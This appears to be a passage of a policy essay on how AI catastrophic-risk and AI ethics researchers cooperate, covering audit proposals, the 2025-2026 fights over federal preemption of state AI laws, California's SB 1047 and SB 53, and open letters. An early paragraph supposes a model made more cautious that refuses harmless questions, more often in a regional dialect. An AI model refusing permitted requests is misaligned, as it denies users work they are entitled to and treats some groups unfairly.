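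Roytburg and Miller, who measured how rarely the two fields write papers together, suggest changes to how researchers work, including a shared benchmark. A model would pass only if it both resisted attempts to trick it into doing something dangerous and treated groups of people fairly. These goals can conflict. If a developer makes a model more cautious, it might refuse 2 percent of harmless questions in standard English but 8 percent in a regional dialect. The model would do better on a safety test but worse on a fairness test, and the developer would have to fix the unfairness to pass the shared benchmark.

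They also want conferences to hold joint sessions for papers that technical and social scientists have written together, with reviewers from both groups. Catastrophic-risk researchers' tools for examining how a model reaches its answers could help auditors find discrimination, and AI ethics researchers' methods for involving the public in design could help settle whose values a model should follow. But researchers would have to let people trained in another field judge their work, which is a risk for anyone early in a career.

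Some people in AI ethics think the two communities disagree too deeply to act together. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, explain the position of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They accept that research on present accountability and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. But they argue that in longtermist calculations, future lives will always outweigh any violation of rights today. As long as that method dominates, they write, "genuine dialogue remains impossible".

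This is a good reason to doubt that the two sides will agree on which harms matter most, but a weaker reason to reject joint action. Many catastrophic-risk researchers don't rely on that calculation, and people with different priorities can support the same law. Müller and Spielkamp describe a concern that both sides might share, which is that human rights violations can erode democracy, and weakened democracies may then be unable to cooperate against an existential threat.

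### Agreeing without agreeing why

A 2021 proposal uses an idea from constitutional law, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do but not on why. In 1948, for instance, countries with very different religions and political systems adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

The proposal's backers think such an agreement makes sense when people can't settle their underlying disagreement soon but share an urgent practical problem. The problems they suggest are military AI, disinformation, the misuse of published research, and systems that watch or manipulate people. Someone who studies surveillance may want strict limits on such systems to protect people's privacy now, while a longtermist may want the same limits because a government that controlled what its citizens believed might impose its values on every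 later generation. To act together, they have to put off the argument about which reason is better.

The backers use history to argue that a united field has more influence. In 2003, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley over the future of nanotechnology left people with a caricature of the subject. By contrast, biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 agreed on standards for genetic engineering. Scientists who united against missile defences also helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited them. Three chosen cases can't show that unity caused these outcomes, especially as the United States and the Soviet Union had their own reasons to sign the treaty.

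The backers also name several risks. An agreement may break when an unforeseen question comes up, because nobody has worked out its limits. It can also lead both sides to settle on a policy before they have talked long enough to find a better one. It may also be so vague that it changes nothing. More people would sign a statement that "developers should be responsible" than would support a certificate that requires particular tests, but the certificate could affect what companies do.

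### An example: independent audits

Both communities have reason to want independent audits of powerful AI models. Catastrophic-risk researchers want outsiders to find dangerous abilities that a company has missed or has an incentive to play down. AI ethics researchers have seen what outsiders can find, for example in Buolamwini and Gebru's tests of commercial face-classifying programs. People in both communities could therefore support a law requiring companies to let outsiders evaluate their models.

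They would start to disagree when someone drafted the details. The table gives typical preferences, which many individuals don't share.

| Question | Catastrophic-risk researchers | AI ethics researchers |
|---|---|---|
| What should auditors examine? | the model's most dangerous abilities and the company's safeguards | the whole system in use, including its data and the people it affects |
| When? | during training and before the company uses the model itself | after release, and again when its use changes |
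| Who should do it? | technical specialists with deep access | people independent of the industry, with a role for those affected |
| Who should see the results? | regulators, with dangerous details kept secret | the public and the courts |

A June 2026 discussion draft of a federal law largely followed the first column. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large frontier developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. The auditors would check whether each company was following its own plan for severe risks. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from one of a few causes, such as a cyberattack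 or a weapon of mass destruction.

A hiring program that unfairly rejected a million applicants would not meet that definition, however much the applicants lost in wages. A company could also pass the audit by following its own weak plan.

A broader law could require both kinds of audit, but they would compete for money and staff. If a public office could carry out 40 audits a year, auditing each of ten developers every six months would leave only 20 for all the software that banks, employers and police forces use.

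People outside the two communities struggle with the same details of auditing. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports on a discussion on 1 December. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said his colleagues were trying to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, said lawmakers must first define what an audit measures. Developers could address Fiefia's concern by paying into a common fund that a regulator uses to hire the auditors. The question of what an audit measures is harder, because the two communities would answer it differently.

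### The campaign against a ban on state AI laws

The broadest joint campaign so far opposed preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the ban was the top priority for large companies including Microsoft and Meta.

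More than 50 civil rights organisations, including the NAACP, asked senators to remove the AI moratorium, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025). Groups from both sides of the divide signed another letter, led by Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online. They included Encode AI, which had helped sponsor a California bill on catastrophic risks, and Access Now, the digital rights group that had resigned from the Partnership on AI.

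In a letter organised by the advocacy group Demand Progress (2025), signatories including teachers, actors and climate campaigners came close to defining an incompletely theorized agreement. They wrote that they would undoubtedly disagree about other parts of the bill, but "when it comes to this provision, we are united". The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* shows that they had little need for a common argument. It lists Encode AI, a group known for its work on catastrophic risk, as opposing the moratorium because of the harm that deepfake pornography and scams already do.

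The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the ban. Public Citizen, a consumer group that had opposed the ban, credits the result to a coalition that included 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and more than 130 advocacy groups. The two research communities were a small part of this effort, and nobody can tell how much difference they made.

The coalition also came closer to losing than the lopsided vote suggests. Senator Ted Cruz had negotiated a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that protected child safety laws and her state's law against copying musicians' voices. According to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Cruz said it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. He had an interest in saying so, but the tactic was sensible, because giving parents and musicians what they wanted might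 have left the other opponents too weak to stop the ban.

The ban's supporters have kept trying, with different offers to its opponents.

| Attempt | What opponents would get | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | at first nothing, then exemptions for child safety and musicians | removed by the Senate |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | no strong federal rules | abandoned by House leaders |
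| Executive order, December 2025 | nothing | lawsuits and threats to withhold money |
| Package of bills, March 2026 | rules on children's safety online | no law |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | published safety information, audits and incident reports | being rewritten |

More than 250 organisations opposed the second attempt to preempt state AI laws, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* describes an alliance of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, who all opposed a blanket ban on state laws without a strong federal law to replace them. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* describes the March plan, which could have appealed to the child-safety groups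 alone.

The FRONTIER Act was a harder test of cooperation between the two communities because it offered something to catastrophic-risk researchers. Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, had also written the June draft, which combined audits with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. More than 130 groups asked Congress to reject their bill, according to the Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. An adviser to Demand Progress's education fund objected that state laws were the only legal safeguards against dangers such as chatbots that push children towards suicide. A catastrophic-risk researcher could reasonably have accepted the bargain, since few states had any power over frontier models. The communities' different priorities matter in a bargain like this because they have to decide what they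 would accept in exchange for a ban on state laws, which they don't have to do when they only want to block one.

Trahan may have found a way to avoid that choice. On 19 November she proposed "floor preemption", under which stronger state laws would survive. If federal law gave companies 15 days to report an accident, a state could still require a report within three days, but could not allow 30. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new models. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, but the Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and may go ahead without him.

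The coalition has been less successful outside Congress. It kept states free to regulate AI but could not make them use that freedom. In Colorado, Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department went to court to challenge a 2024 law meant to protect people from discrimination by AI, and the state replaced the law in May 2026 before any judge had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law had lost many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

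### California's two bills

In 2024, a coalition backed SB 1047, a California bill on AI. The bill's sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, Encode AI (then Encode Justice), and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. Hinton and Bengio supported it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women. They agreed that developers of the most expensive models should have to take precautions against mass casualties and damage of $500 million or more, and undergo yearly checks by outside auditors.

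The bill left out bias, surveillance and job losses, and its opponents criticized it for this. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, complained that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored proven risks such as discrimination and deepfakes. Investors and many academics also opposed it, partly because they feared that developers would be liable for what other people did with their open-weight models.

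When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for high-risk decisions. An AI ethics researcher could have made the same argument. It's impossible to know how much this argument influenced him, since he was also under heavy pressure from the industry. He had signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, several of them on deepfakes, so SB 1047 had not kept the state from paying attention to other AI issues.

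Encode AI and Economic Security California Action tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a much less demanding bill, this time alongside the Secure AI Project. The law requires safety frameworks and incident reports, and it protects employees who report dangers. It also plans a public computing cluster for researchers, which appeals to people who worry that a few companies control AI. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits, which would have let outsiders check the companies' claims, and the coalition gave up that requirement to get the bill passed. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

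### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The organisers had learned from 2023, when many AI ethics researchers objected to the institute's pause letter and to the one-sentence statement on extinction. According to Sætra, the list of expert critics is very long and includes Safiya Noble, Deb Raji, Gebru, Bender and Whittaker.

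The new statement listed extinction as only one of several concerns, alongside lost jobs, freedoms and dignity. More than 100,000 people with widely differing politics eventually signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

Müller and Spielkamp complain that people who discuss superintelligence treat it as inevitable instead of asking what kinds of AI people want. The statement partly addresses this complaint by making its ban depend on public support. But Gebru denies that companies are close to building superintelligence, and she would have to accept that they are in order to sign. The ban would also do nothing about systems already in use, such as facial recognition.

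The signatories did not specify who would enforce the ban or how to determine whether scientists agreed. No ban followed, and the developers continued their work. Because the demand was very short, it attracted a wide coalition but gave governments little to put into a law.

### The letter on surveillance and weapons

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to punish Anthropic for refusing to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that kill without human oversight. Hundreds of employees of Google and OpenAI, two of Anthropic's rivals, signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands.

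Surveillance is a central concern of AI ethics, and people in both communities have campaigned against autonomous weapons for years. People could sign the letter without taking a view on extinction or on whether companies should slow down. The letter covered surveillance only inside the United States, so it offered nothing to people elsewhere, and it left out other military uses of AI, such as choosing targets for human soldiers to attack.

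The signatories also recognised a collective action problem. They argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in, and that this worked only while neither knew where the other stood. This reasoning treats the situation as a stag hunt, in which each side will cooperate if it is assured that the other will. The events that followed looked more like a prisoner's dilemma. The administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same week. OpenAI said its contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance, and it tightened the wording after critics doubted this. Google later signed the deal over which Turner resigned.

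The employees had shown that people with different fears could agree within days. But they could not sign or refuse a contract, and the company that did refuse one suffered consequences.

### What would critics want before backing a slowdown?

In autumn 2026 the developers themselves asked for restraint, and leading AI ethics researchers, including Gebru, were suspicious. People in AI ethics could join the earlier campaigns without helping the companies, because Microsoft and Meta wanted the ban on state laws, OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, and the staff letter put pressure on employers. Supporting Amodei's appeal would have meant siding with a company they were trying to restrain.

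Critics have asked for control from outside the company, which the White House accord doesn't provide because the companies hire the auditors. They have also asked for liability, as Gebru and her co-authors did in their 2023 reply to the pause letter.

Amodei's November proposal partly covers both, because the authorities could block a dangerous model and companies would still be liable for carelessness. Such terms also have support outside the two communities. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports, liability rules, and government power to stop companies from deploying models that pose catastrophic risks.

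The developers' plans do less to address representation. Müller and Spielkamp want decisions to be inclusive and give weight to the communities AI affects, and they want many kinds of people to contribute to assessments of its effect on fundamental rights. Gebru, too, wants citizens to have a say. A law could, for example, give unions and civil rights groups seats on the body that appoints auditors. Many of these groups, including actors' and teachers' unions, already belong to the coalition against preemption. A few seats would not guarantee much influence, but they would let outsiders see what the auditors were looking for and object.

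Critics could also ask that any law to slow down new models cover systems already in use. That would make the law harder to pass, and some catastrophic-risk researchers might not want to wait for it. At the December discussion, Fiefia suggested that states keep control of matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Each community could then campaign in a different legislature without competing for debate time. None of the three speakers was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

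Trahan's floor would allow such a division, but someone would have to decide which state laws count as "more protective". If one state made auditors publish everything they found and federal law kept dangerous details secret, an AI ethics researcher might call the state law stronger, while a catastrophic-risk researcher might call it reckless.
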